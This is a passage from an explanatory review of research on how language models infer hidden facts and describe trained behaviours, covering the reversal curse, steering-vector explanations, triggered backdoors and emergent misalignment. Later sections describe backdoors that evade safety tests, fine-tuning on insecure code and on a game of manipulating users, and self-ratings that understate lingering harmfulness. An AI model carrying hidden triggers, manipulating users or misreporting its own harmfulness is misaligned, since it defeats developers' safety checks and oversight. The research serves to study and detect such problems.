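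This is good evidence that missing knowledge about inverses isn't the main cause. However, these small models also did much worse in the reverse direction when the fact was in the prompt, a task GPT-3 had handled almost perfectly. The small models had only seen statements about people in one order and may have learned a general tendency to answer in that order, which is a somewhat different problem from the reverse fact being missing from the weights. The study covers a narrow set of relations in text made from templates, and the researchers did not test whether a pretrained model shows the same pattern.

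### Reasoning before the answer

A model that stores only the forward fact could still answer a reverse question by searching with forward queries, much as GPT-4 did when it listed celebrities and their mothers before answering. It would generate a name, retrieve that person's description, compare it with the question, and try another name if the two didn't match.

Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to do this. They first fine-tuned it on the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*. Some examples asked for a random name from the dataset, so the model practiced writing every name. Next, they showed it a few examples of useful reasoning and applied reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. They tested it on 30 people whose names had never been the answer to a description at any stage of training.

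Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts per question, so practice at writing the names had not been enough. With reasoning, it scored well above chance. When asked about a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it went through fictional people one by one, rejecting Cassidy Hammond because she was an architect and Tessa Montgomery because she was a hoverboard racer, until it found a match.

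Accuracy on a single attempt remained low, well below that of a model with all the facts in its prompt. The search fails if the model never generates the right name, and the model often made mistakes when checking a candidate. On questions it could answer by combining two forward facts, the reasoning model did about as well as one with the facts in its prompt. One would expect this difference from the look-up argument, because combining forward facts doesn't require finding a name from its description.

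The failure persisted in models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed it after ordinary fine-tuning. So did Gemma 3, a smaller Google model with 4 billion weights, which scored near 0% in the reverse direction in tests by Coda-Forno and colleagues. Neither experiment included a model released in 2026. A correct answer from a newer chatbot about a famous person would not show that the failure is gone, because we don't know what text the chatbot was trained on, and it may search through names before it replies.

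## 2024: inferring hidden facts from scattered training examples

*Connecting the Dots* (June 2024) used training text that contained only clues to each fact, as in the example of City 50337, whereas the training text in the reversal experiments stated each fact outright.

Evans worried in his 2023 talk that deleting dangerous facts from the training text may not be enough, because clues could remain, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. Treutlein and colleagues, including Evans, took up this worry.

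Each of the five experiments has its own hidden facts and thousands of training examples that give partial evidence of them. The test questions differ in kind from the training examples, and the model has to answer them immediately. The training data contains no examples of the test questions, with one exception in the Functions task.

### A city known only by its distances

In the Locations task, five codenames stand for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. One training question is about the distance between Santiago and City 50337, and the answer is 11,800 kilometers. Another is about compass direction, and the answer is "City 50337 is North of Kinshasa."

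For each hidden city, the researchers picked 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away. They asked for the distance in five wordings and the direction in another five, which made 5,000 examples, and added 45 comparisons among the hidden cities. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to every distance, converted about half the distances to miles, and rounded the results to the nearest hundred. These changes made a model unlikely to recognize a distance from its pretraining text.

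One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around Santiago. A circle around Sydney crosses the first at two points at most, and a third circle usually shows which is right. With errors of up to 200 km, each circle becomes a wide band, and it takes many bands to narrow down the location. The model never reads two of these examples together, so it can combine them only through the small changes each one makes to its weights.

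Every prompt began by describing the model as an assistant at a GPS company that encodes real cities as ID numbers, so the model did not have to work out that City 50337 was a real place.

The researchers fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models, each with its own set of codenames. The models' estimates of distances to new cities at least 2,000 km away were off by 283 km on average. They named the correct city for a codename 56% of the time. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the models gave the same answer when the prompt contained a random codename. A model that always answered "Paris" would do no better than this baseline, which can't be much above 20% with five hidden cities.

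The question about food takes another step, because the model has to connect the city to its country's cooking. The options for City 50337 included boeuf bourguignon, beef Wellington and dishes from other nearby countries. On average, the models gave the correct dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five options.

When the wrong options were the correct country's neighbours, even an untrained model tended to pick the country in the middle, which was the correct answer. For Paris, the researchers therefore used the countries around Belgium, including France, as the options.

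The choice of cities also made the task easier. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models took it for Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby places in Turkey. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling it from a small French city. The researchers attribute this to a strong preference for famous cities from pretraining, so they chose five famous cities. The 56% is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would identify an obscure place.

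### Coins, functions and parities

The Coins task replaces exact clues with random ones. Four coins with names such as KLS appear in short Python programs. Two are fair, one is biased toward heads, and one is biased toward tails. The biased coins land on their more likely side 70% of the time in half of the training runs and 80% in the other half. Each training example contains the result of one flip. Even an ideal statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% reliability.

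GPT-3.5 beat the baseline when the researchers asked whether a coin was more likely to land heads, or whether to bet 25 or 75 on it. It could not tell biased coins from fair ones, but GPT-4 did this well. When asked whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%, every model favoured 80%, but models trained on 80% coins favoured it more strongly. The researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models using only how strongly each model favoured 80%. The models had picked up the difference, but a single model's answer was of little use for working out which bias it had been trained on.

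The models also exaggerated the bias. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time in training, they gave heads a probability of over 90%, although predicting exactly 80% would have minimized the training loss. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that OpenAI's earlier training of these models or an undisclosed feature of its fine-tuning service might be responsible.

In the Functions task, a training example is a program that imports a function with a meaningless name, such as "kwoats", and prints its value for one number. For kwoats(−75) the answer is −19, which fits a function that divides by 4 and rounds down. There were 19 functions, with inputs from −99 to 98 and about 13 examples for each input. Four of the tests gave these results for GPT-3.5:

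| Test | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the function's definition in Python | 43% | 3% |
| Pick the right description from five | 74% | 20% |
| Given an output, name an input that produces it | 60% | 11% |
| Apply one function to the result of another | 23% | 8% |

The last test is the exception mentioned above. It was too hard for the models without help, so the researchers trained them on combinations of eight functions and tested them on the remaining functions. The improvement is small, and *Connecting the Dots* elsewhere reports a margin of only 6 points over the baseline.

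The models might have done well because formulas like *x* + 14 are common in pretraining text. To check, the researchers trained more models on functions that add or subtract a random constant of up to 1,000, and these models could write definitions such as *x* + 883.

Parity Learning is a classic hard problem in learning theory. Eight variables each have the value 0 or 1. Each training example gives the remainder when the sum of four to six of them is divided by 2. If A + B + C + D leaves 0 and A + B + C + D + E leaves 1, then E must be 1, but neither example shows this alone. The model needs some five-term sums to determine the values, because swapping all the zeros and ones would leave the remainders of four-term and six-term sums unchanged.

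When the researchers asked for the value of one variable, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer an average probability of 80%, compared with a baseline of at most about 50%. It could also use the values in other programs, for instance, to decide which of two words to print. The result also held for Meta's Llama 3.

However, this version of the problem is easier than the classic one because the researchers drew the variables for each sum with replacement. A variable that occurs twice has no effect on the remainder, so with eight variables, about 18% of the five-term sums reduce to a single variable. Those examples almost directly reveal a hidden value, although the model still has to work out which terms cancel.

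### A hidden fact without a name

One could argue that all four tasks teach the model a new word. For example, training gives "City 50337" the meaning of "Paris", and every later question uses that name. The researchers worried that a name gives the model a place to store what it infers and also signals that there is something to infer, so they designed Mixture of Functions without one.

Each training run used two of five functions, such as *x* − 1 and 3*x*. Each training example uses one of them and gives three inputs with their outputs. One example maps 76 to 75, 45 to 44 and −19 to −20, and the next might map −26 to −78. The only instruction is to map the input to the output. The text doesn't name either function or indicate that there are two.

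The models learned the training task almost perfectly. The researchers then asked which of the five functions could have been chosen, and counted an answer as correct only if it listed exactly the right two. GPT-3.5 was right less than 20% of the time. A random guess among the ten possible pairs would be right 10% of the time, and the model beat the baseline. It also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were, or what the largest or smallest possible output was for a given input.

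This is the hardest of the five results to dismiss, because the training data contains no word whose meaning the model could have learned. The number of functions is a property of the whole dataset, and no example mentions it. But this result is also the weakest. Scores varied a lot with the wording of the prompt, and most test prompts began with a training instruction and some inputs, with the answers blanked out. The researchers acknowledge that the models could still have tied what they learned to this format. For example, a model might have worked out what it would have written for the blanked-out answers and picked the functions that matched.

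### The same examples in the prompt

The researchers also gave a GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned up to 200 training examples in the prompt and asked the same questions, again without letting it write out any reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks. On Locations, Coins and Parity Learning, it did essentially no better than the baselines, and going from 10 examples to 200 helped little or not at all.

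The reversal experiments had the opposite outcome, since models succeeded when the facts were in the prompt but failed after being trained on them. Whether training or prompting is the better way to give a model information therefore depends on the task.

The comparison favors fine-tuning, and the researchers did not intend it as a fair contest between the two methods. They picked the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do, and fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples. GPT-4o, a later model, did better than GPT-3.5 with the Locations examples in its prompt, but still worse than the fine-tuned models.

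The result does help answer the earlier question of whether a model combines its premises during training or when it answers. If GPT-3.5 can't identify Paris from 200 distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling distances from memory without writing them out. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models probably inferred the hidden facts during training.

### What larger models gained and what the models missed

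GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, which excluded Functions because of the cost. On Locations, GPT-4 was also better at the training task, with an error of about 180 km compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, it predicted the training examples no better than GPT-3.5 but answered more of the questions about the hidden facts correctly. Better learning of the training data therefore can't explain the improvement on those three tasks.

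The researchers had tuned the training settings on GPT-3.5 only, which if anything put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. But OpenAI has not published how the two models differ or how its service fine-tunes them, so the difference in their results may not be due to size. Among the Llama 3 models, the one with 8 billion weights did better than the one with 70 billion when asked for a variable's value, but the larger model did better on some of the other tests.

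Some of the failures are hard to explain. GPT-3.5 could define *x* − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define *x* + 5. It often answered with *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3, as if it had learned that the function adds a small number but not which one. The researchers offer several possible reasons for the gap between *x* − 1 and *x* + 5, including noise, but don't settle on any of them. The model also struggled with functions that multiply and then add, such as −5*x* + 3. When a function's random name began with "py", the model sometimes printed the kind of text that Python displays for a function object.

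Computing a function and stating its definition also turned out to be largely separate abilities. In the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, a co-author compared how well each model computed a function on inputs outside the training range with how well it defined the function, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. One model computed 1.75*x* correctly for 82% of such inputs, but when asked for the definition it gave answers such as 3.5*x*, 2*x* and 1.5*x*.

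### One added vector

In July 2025, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked at what fine-tuning changes inside a model that makes such inferences. They used Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights and a common fine-tuning method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. If a layer reads the activations **x** and normally outputs **h**, the layer with LoRA outputs

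$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h + BA\,\mathbf x$$

Training adjusts only the matrices *A* and *B*. The added term depends on **x**, so it could in principle point in a different direction for every word the model reads.

Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on a single layer and recorded the added term for 20 tokens of a training prompt and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line. The fine-tuned layer was therefore doing little more than adding one fixed vector **v**, in varying amounts:

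$$BA\,\mathbf x \approx c(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf v$$

Researchers call a fixed vector that they add to a model's activations a steering vector. To test whether one was enough, Wang and colleagues removed LoRA and added a constant vector in its direction. On the Functions task, this preserved the ability in the early layers, although the results were more variable and somewhat worse. They then trained a vector from scratch, without LoRA, and it did as well as LoRA or better on three of their four tasks:

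| Task | Result with one trained vector | Where they added it |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Model describes itself correctly | Last token before the answer |
| Functions | Works in early layers | Tokens of the function's name |
| Locations | Works in a few middle layers (tested with Tokyo) | Tokens of the city's codename |
| Risky choices only after a trigger phrase | Learns the behaviour but can't report it | Last token before the answer |

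The last row is inconclusive because ordinary LoRA also failed to produce a model that could report its trigger. Wang and colleagues did not test Coins, Parity Learning or Mixture of Functions. Mixture of Functions would have been especially informative, since its training data has no codename at which to add a vector.

They propose that the model already has an internal representation of, for example, Tokyo, which it uses to answer questions about distance, food and everything else. Training finds a vector that moves the activations for the codename towards this representation. This shift lowers the loss on the distance examples and also changes the answers to all the other questions. Commenters on LessWrong had suggested much the same explanation in 2024, but without measurements.

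Some of the evidence fits this idea well. When Wang and colleagues translated the vector for safe choices into the words it most promotes, they found "lowering", "cautious" and related words in several languages. The vector for Tokyo, however, gave only unrelated fragments. The difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the codename is an obvious candidate for such a vector. Adding this difference worked in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in quite different directions from it and varied between training runs. Many different vectors can evidently have the same effect, so Tokyo can't be represented by a single direction that training has to find.

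It is also uncertain whether GPT-3.5 worked this way. On Functions and Locations, Gemma made the inference only when LoRA was limited to one layer. With LoRA on every layer, it learned the training task but almost never identified the hidden fact. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which weights its service adjusted for the 2024 experiments. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) later applied the same method elsewhere, extracting a vector and using it to reproduce a behaviour that a model had learned in fine-tuning.

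### Inverting a function and reversing a fact

The 60% score for finding an input seems to conflict with the reversal curse. In training, the model always read the input and then produced the output, but in the test it read an output, such as −44, and had to produce an input. Some of the questions were easy, because a function such as "is the number even?" has many inputs for each output and any of them counted as correct. But the baseline, which partly accounts for this, was only 11%.

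Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why the curse does not apply. Their functions are simple rules, while "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" is an arbitrary link between two new things. The models also learned how to invert functions in pretraining. If training has led a model to treat a codename as "subtract 11", it can find which number gives −44 by solving *n* − 11 = −44. It gets −33 without having to retrieve the pair (−33, −44) from memory in either order. A model can't calculate Daphne Barrington's name this way, because nothing in the description determines it.

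The codename is also in the prompt, so the model goes from name to function, as it did in training. A test of the reversal curse would describe the function and ask for its name.

*Connecting the Dots* includes questions that look like this, such as which of five codenames refers to a place in France, or which of five names represents *n* + 5. The models did better than chance on these, but the prompt always listed the names. A model could therefore answer using only forward look-ups, checking what each name stands for against the question. None of the tests required the model to produce a codename that wasn't already in the prompt.

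The training set-up gives a reason to expect failure on that test. In the Functions task, the loss covered only the outputs, so the model was not trained to write a name like "kwoats". In the experiments with a directly trained vector, failure is certain because the program adds the vector only where the codename appears. If a prompt mentions Tokyo but no codename, every activation is the same as before training, so the model is no more likely to answer with the codename.

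## 2025: models that describe behaviours they were trained to show

The hidden facts in *Connecting the Dots* were about cities, coins and functions. In January 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues published *Tell me about yourself*, in which the hidden fact was the model's own behaviour. They fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as taking risks or writing insecure code, then asked them about themselves. The models could often describe the habit, although no training text had described it. But when the habit appeared only after a trigger in the prompt, the models could not by default say what the trigger was. The researchers linked this failure to the reversal curse.

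### Risky choices

In the risk experiment, each training example asks the model to choose between a riskier option and a safer one, such as an even chance of $120 or a certain $50. Some models train on examples where the answer is always the riskier option, and others on examples where it is always the safer one. The examples never label either option as risky or safe. The model that called itself "risk-loving" in Evans's summary had trained on the riskier answers.

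The design rules out some simple explanations. The model can't be repeating a description from its training data, because the data contained none. It can't be basing its answer on its past choices either, because the prompt doesn't show them. Models trained to be cautious reported the opposite, so the answers don't come from a general tendency to claim boldness. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) conclude that two explanations remain. The model may have some access to its own tendencies, or the training that made it take risks may also have made it describe itself as a risk-taker.

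*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* replicates the result in Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights. The researchers asked the fine-tuned model whether it preferred risk or safety, how they had trained it to choose between lotteries, and where it stood on a risk scale from 0 to 100. They classified all of its answers as self-aware. However, the question about lotteries already reveals that the model has a trained habit and what the habit concerns.

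Very little had to change inside the model. The researchers used the smallest possible version of LoRA, on a single layer, with two lists of numbers, **a** and **b**, in place of the matrices *A* and *B*. The layer's output **h** for the activations **x** becomes

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h+s\,(\mathbf a^{\top}\mathbf x)\,\mathbf b$$

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. The list **a** determines which inputs the layer responds to, and **b** is what it adds to the output when it responds.

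This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning pushes activations towards a representation the model already has, in this case its representation of risk. The same push would make "risk" a more likely answer to a question about preferences, so the model could describe itself correctly without using any record of its choices.

### Insecure code and a word game

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to write code with security holes and to play a game in which the model tries to get the other person to say a secret word. The model wins if it never says the word itself and the person says it without guessing that it's the secret word.

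The replication covered both habits. A programming version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights was trained on insecure code, and a larger Gemma 2 model learned the game with the secret words "ring" and "spring". The smaller adapter changes one layer, as in the formula above, and the larger one changes every layer.

| Habit | Self-aware answers, smaller adapter | Self-aware answers, larger adapter |
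|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Word game, "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Word game, "spring" | 56% | 68% |

The game is the most interesting case because a winning player never writes the secret word. The researchers later asked the model to define the word it had been trained to get the user to say, or to pick it from a list of ten, so the model had to identify a word it had learned not to write.

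The replication gives no scores for models without the fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much of each percentage comes from training. Another test partly makes up for this. The researchers extracted a vector from each fine-tuned model and added it to a model asked about the other habit. Only 18% to 22% of answers about code counted as self-aware with the risk vector, and 10% or 11% of answers about risk did with the insecure-code vector. The two vectors were also almost unrelated in direction.

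So fine-tuning does not seem to give models a general ability to observe themselves. If it did, a vector from one habit should help with the other. The researchers suggest that the models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for each subject.

### A hundred characters

A push towards risk may be enough to explain one broad habit, but it is less clear how a model could keep many habits separate, each belonging to a different character. Plunkett and colleagues came close to testing this in May 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 characters, including Macbeth shopping for a condo and Thor buying a refrigerator.

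Each kind of decision involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The character then chose the option with the higher total

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

where *o<sub>i</sub>* is the option's value on attribute *i* and ω<sub>i</sub> is the weight the character gives it. A character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no help in guessing the weights. The training data showed 50 choices per character and never stated a weight.

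The researchers had the fine-tuned models make new choices, and estimated from these how heavily the models actually weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each one. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

This is harder than giving a one-word answer about risk, and one fixed vector could hardly produce 500 different weights. If Wang and colleagues' explanation applies here, the model probably needs a different vector for each kind of decision.

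But the experiment doesn't show that the model can keep different characters' tastes separate. Only Macbeth chose between condos, so the model could have linked the weights to condos and ignored Macbeth. A cleaner test would give two characters opposite tastes in the same thing.

Plunkett and colleagues made the reports more accurate by fine-tuning the models on correct reports for half of the characters. The correlations for the other half then rose to about 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences that the models already had, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The researchers say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

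### Habits with a trigger

Some models behave normally until a particular word, phrase or other signal appears in the prompt. Researchers call this a backdoor, and the signal its trigger. Safety tests that don't include the trigger will miss the backdoor. It would therefore be useful if a model could report whether its behaviour depends on a trigger and, if so, what the trigger is.

Betley and colleagues tried the first question on models that took risks only when a trigger was present. Their models had some success, but the result has not transferred well to other models. Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma 3 model on this task, and it learned the behaviour but couldn't report it. When asked whether it had a backdoor, it did worse than before fine-tuning.

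They suggest that the single vector they added at the end of every prompt may make the model search the prompt for something like the trigger, whose activations then push the model towards risk. If so, the search would find nothing in a prompt without the trigger. The evidence for this is preliminary.

The second question is harder, and here the reversal curse comes in. Let *t* be the trigger, *c* the rest of the prompt and *r* the response. Fine-tuning of this kind minimizes the model's surprise at the response:

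$$L=-\sum_{k}\log p(r_k\mid t,c,r_{<k})$$

where *r<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*-th token of the response and *r*<sub>&lt;k</sub> the tokens before it. The trigger appears only to the right of the bar, as something the model reads. Asking which prompt sets off the behaviour is a reverse query, because the model then has to write the trigger. The situation is even less favourable than in the experiment with invented celebrities, where the loss at least covered the whole sentence. Here the model gets no practice at writing the trigger in any context.

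The reversal curse, public for sixteen months by January 2025, implied that models would fail to produce their triggers. So Betley and colleagues added reversed examples to the training data, which gave the model a response and asked for a prompt that could have led to it. With these examples, large models such as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o could produce their triggers.

The success supports the diagnosis only weakly, because the test had the same form as the added examples. The model was given a response and wrote a prompt, which was checked for the trigger. As with the cures for fact recall, almost any theory would predict that a model gets better at a direction it has practised.

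In *From Poisoned to Aware* (October 2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues found that smaller models gained almost nothing from reversed examples. They asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to reason about themselves and propose a trigger. They then scored the overlap between each model's best guess and the true trigger, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Both models scored 0 without reversed examples, and 0.02 and 0.042 with them, even with 200 guesses per question.

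Shen and colleagues think the models were too small to reason well about themselves and that their backdoors were more complex than the earlier ones. In the test, the model also had to name the trigger, but the reversed examples had only trained it to write whole prompts. Any of these could explain the low scores.

They then used reinforcement learning. The model proposed triggers, a program checked whether each one set off the behaviour, and successful guesses earned a reward. After a while the model began to name the right trigger, improving abruptly within a few training steps. This may be useful as a defence, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the model received feedback on its guesses and could have found the trigger by trial and error.

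In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, from the same month, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn a general ability to recognise triggered behaviours. They made thousands of fine-tuned copies of a model, each of which kept bringing up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt contained that copy's own three-digit code. They then trained an add-on meant to make any of these copies name its topic. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.

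Without the add-on, the copies revealed almost nothing when asked what topic they had been trained on, and copies of one small model scored 1.21 on average. With the add-on, the average was 4.76 across 100 copies that had not been used to train it. The weights therefore contained information about the topic, even though the copies could not report it unaided.

Goel and colleagues next trained the add-on to name the code. It failed on all 100 test copies for each of the five models. Random guessing would have averaged about 0.5 correct answers out of 500, so the add-on had learned nothing useful about triggers. It had plenty of practice at writing codes, since it had trained on 4,660 copies whose codes were known. But practice with some triggers did not help with others, just as seeing other facts in both orders had not helped Berglund and colleagues' models.

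One possible explanation comes from the formula for the smallest version of LoRA, which Goel and colleagues also used for these copies. In that formula, **b** determines what the model adds to its activations, and **a** determines which inputs make it do so. Setting off some of the behaviour described by **b** is enough to reveal the topic, but to reveal the code, the model would have to work out which input matches **a** and write it. This is the difference between reading and writing a name that Nanda described in 2023.

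Goel and colleagues offer a similar explanation but call it partly speculation. They compare the task to reading a short computer program that prints "yes" only for one scrambled password. A reader can see that the program may print "yes", but finding the password is much harder. If they are right, the order of the training text is not the only reason triggers are hard to identify, and reversed examples work by giving the model a separate way to reach the answer.

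### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such models can describe the change in their behaviour. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning the same models on correct answers or secure code.

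At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were and had the models rate themselves on six scales, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. Some of the ratings were indirect. For example, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating across all six traits was 0.04 before the fine-tuning, 0.53 after the bad examples and 0.19 after the good ones. The ratings for harmfulness alone, averaged over the three model sizes, show how well this tracked behaviour:

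| Model | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, including those without any fine-tuning, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79.

The trivia models' self-ratings call for some caution, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers may also give a wrong answer when asked whether it is harmful. The original model would have said no, so the wrong answer is yes, which happens to be correct. Training on right answers would then restore the original reply. The code models are better evidence because their training examples contained no false statements about the world. Their self-ratings rose too, though by less.

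The second row of the table matters most for anyone hoping to use self-reports as a safety check. The corrective training reduced the trivia models' harmfulness by about two fifths, but it reduced their own ratings of it by more than three quarters. The largest model had almost recovered. The smaller ones rated themselves as nearly harmless but were still much more harmful than they had been originally. A developer who relied on the ratings would have concluded too early that the corrective training had worked.

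### What "aware" can mean

These experiments show that a model can correctly describe a behaviour in words its training data did not use for that behaviour. They don't show how the model arrives at the description. *Imprint Reader* (2026), a study of how to read behaviour from changes in a model's weights, calls the 2025 result "partial awareness".

*Looking Inward* (2024) had made a stronger claim, that models have privileged access to information about themselves. It reported that models could learn to predict properties of their own hypothetical answers better than other models trained on the same data could predict them. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its answer internally and reporting a property of it, which would be a very limited kind of introspection.

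The most extensive challenge to broader claims came in September 2026. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 models on nine sets of behavioural tests, covering such things as bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. They asked each model to predict how often it would show a behaviour in different situations. For example, it had to estimate how often it would abandon a correct answer in law or in chemistry if the user objected. They then compared the predictions with what the model did, and with predictions that did not depend on self-knowledge:

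| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
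| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's statements about itself therefore predicted its behaviour no better than its statements about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar think models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text and apply it to themselves. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Larger, newer models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement.

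This doesn't contradict the result on risky choices. Blandfort and Pawar mostly studied tendencies that the models already had, and they scored whether a model could predict in which situations it would behave worse. One model predicted that it would never give in to a user on any subject, which earned no credit because the prediction was the same for every subject. Betley and colleagues had trained a model to lean strongly in one direction and asked it which direction that was. A model might be able to identify that direction without being able to predict in which situations it would behave worse.

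The comparison with AI in general would still be useful for the earlier experiments. Plunkett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 for preferences that GPT-4o had before any fine-tuning, but a model with ordinary common sense about condos might have scored as high.

When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on measurements of their past behaviour, the models got better at the predictions they had practised. But the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described the models as they were before it. Models also have trouble predicting how training will change them. When Hunter and colleagues asked models how training on one trait would change another, the models got the direction right 60% of the time.

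## One account for both: training stores what lowers the loss

A model trained on distances to a hidden city can name the city, and a model trained on risky choices can describe its tendency to take risks. But a model trained on a sentence that gives Daphne Barrington's name before her description can't produce the name from the description. The usefulness account, that training stores only what lowers the loss on the training text, might explain both the successes and the failure. On this view, a model learns that City 50337 is Paris because that makes thousands of distances easier to predict. It doesn't learn to produce Barrington's name from "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" because doing so doesn't help it predict any of its training text.

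The idea is spread over two forum comments and two papers. Each explains part of the evidence, and they don't all use "useful" in the same sense.

### Text that rarely needs the reverse

Berglund and colleagues submitted their paper on 21 September 2023, and the usefulness account appeared in the online discussion that followed. A commenter, apparently the essayist Gwern Branwen, argued that training puts little pressure on a language model to learn reversals, since nobody asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. If a question never appears in the training text, failing on it can't hurt the model's performance, so critics need some other reason to care about the failure.

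Branwen also pointed out that a two-way look-up is harder to build into a network than a one-way look-up. The model would also have to learn which relations it can reverse, because "A mothered B" does not make B the mother of A.

He saw that this argument would be weaker if reverse questions were individually rare but common as a class, because a model with a general solution would then do noticeably better. He doubted this, and wrote that he would be surprised if any fix for reversal led to large gains on benchmarks that weren't built to require reversal. He suggested pretraining models on text that includes reversed copies and comparing how they improve with scale.

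This is close to a forecast. In 2024 Golovneva's group reported that training on reversed text also improved ordinary performance. An update in the same discussion called this "mildly surprising", but not very, since models that learn from the words on both sides usually do better. Branwen didn't specify how large a gain would count, so it is hard to say whether he was wrong.

Evans, replying to him, mentioned a different kind of inference, in which a model works out that a coin is biased from the results of many flips scattered across documents with different wording. The Coins experiment tested nearly the same thing nine months later, but Evans didn't say what result he expected. The usefulness account would have predicted that training stores the bias, because knowing it makes the flips easier to predict. It would have left open whether the model could report the bias in words, because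 predicting the flips never requires that.

### A new name for an old concept

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and neuroscience, gave the other half of this account in 2024. He did so in a comment on the 21 June forum post announcing *Connecting the Dots*, which had come out the day before. His example was a model fine-tuned on about 32,000 input–output pairs from a function f that subtracts 176 from its input.

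Before fine-tuning, he argued, the model can already work with the idea of "x − 176". Anyone can ask GPT-4 about that function and get sensible answers, so something inside the network must represent it. The name "f" doesn't activate this representation in particular, but it presumably activates every such representation to some tiny, random extent. Each training step then strengthens the connection between "f" and the one that gives the right outputs. He divided the process into three stages:

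1. The earliest layers register that the prompt contains "f".
2. Slightly later layers enter a state that amounts to the idea of "x − 176".
3. The remaining layers draw conclusions from that idea and write an answer.

On this account, fine-tuning builds only the connection from the first stage to the second. Pretraining has already built the rest, including the ability to state a function such as "x − 176", because that ability helps a model predict program code and maths homework.

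Byrnes thought the model didn't need to have seen the particular function before, since a model can work with the idea of Gandalf as a Martian pirate even if no training text mentions it. He didn't think a name was essential either. For Mixture of Functions, where the functions have no names, he suggested that the form of the prompt, or any input at all, might activate the concept.

He now found the results unsurprising and had doubts about calling them "reasoning". Another commenter agreed about the mechanism but hadn't thought it obvious that a model trained only to predict a function's outputs could then write the function's definition. The commenter also worried about what would happen if training built further patterns on top of such hidden ones, since nobody would know what they were. A reader who later reviewed the post wrote that training naturally finds the general solution because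 it is simpler and more efficient than memorizing, but admitted, "I would not have predicted this".

The steering vectors that Wang and colleagues found in 2025 fit Byrnes's second stage well, though they measured the vectors in a different model and on only some of the tasks.

### Both halves in numbers

A small example with invented numbers shows how one rule can produce both results. The model's vocabulary is two names, A and A′, and two descriptions, B and B′. Its only weights are a four-by-four table of scores, where *W*[*x*, *y*] is the score for writing *y* after reading *x*. It turns these scores into probabilities in the same way as the one-layer model in Zhu and colleagues' 2024 proof. All entries start at zero, so each token has a 25% probability of following any token.

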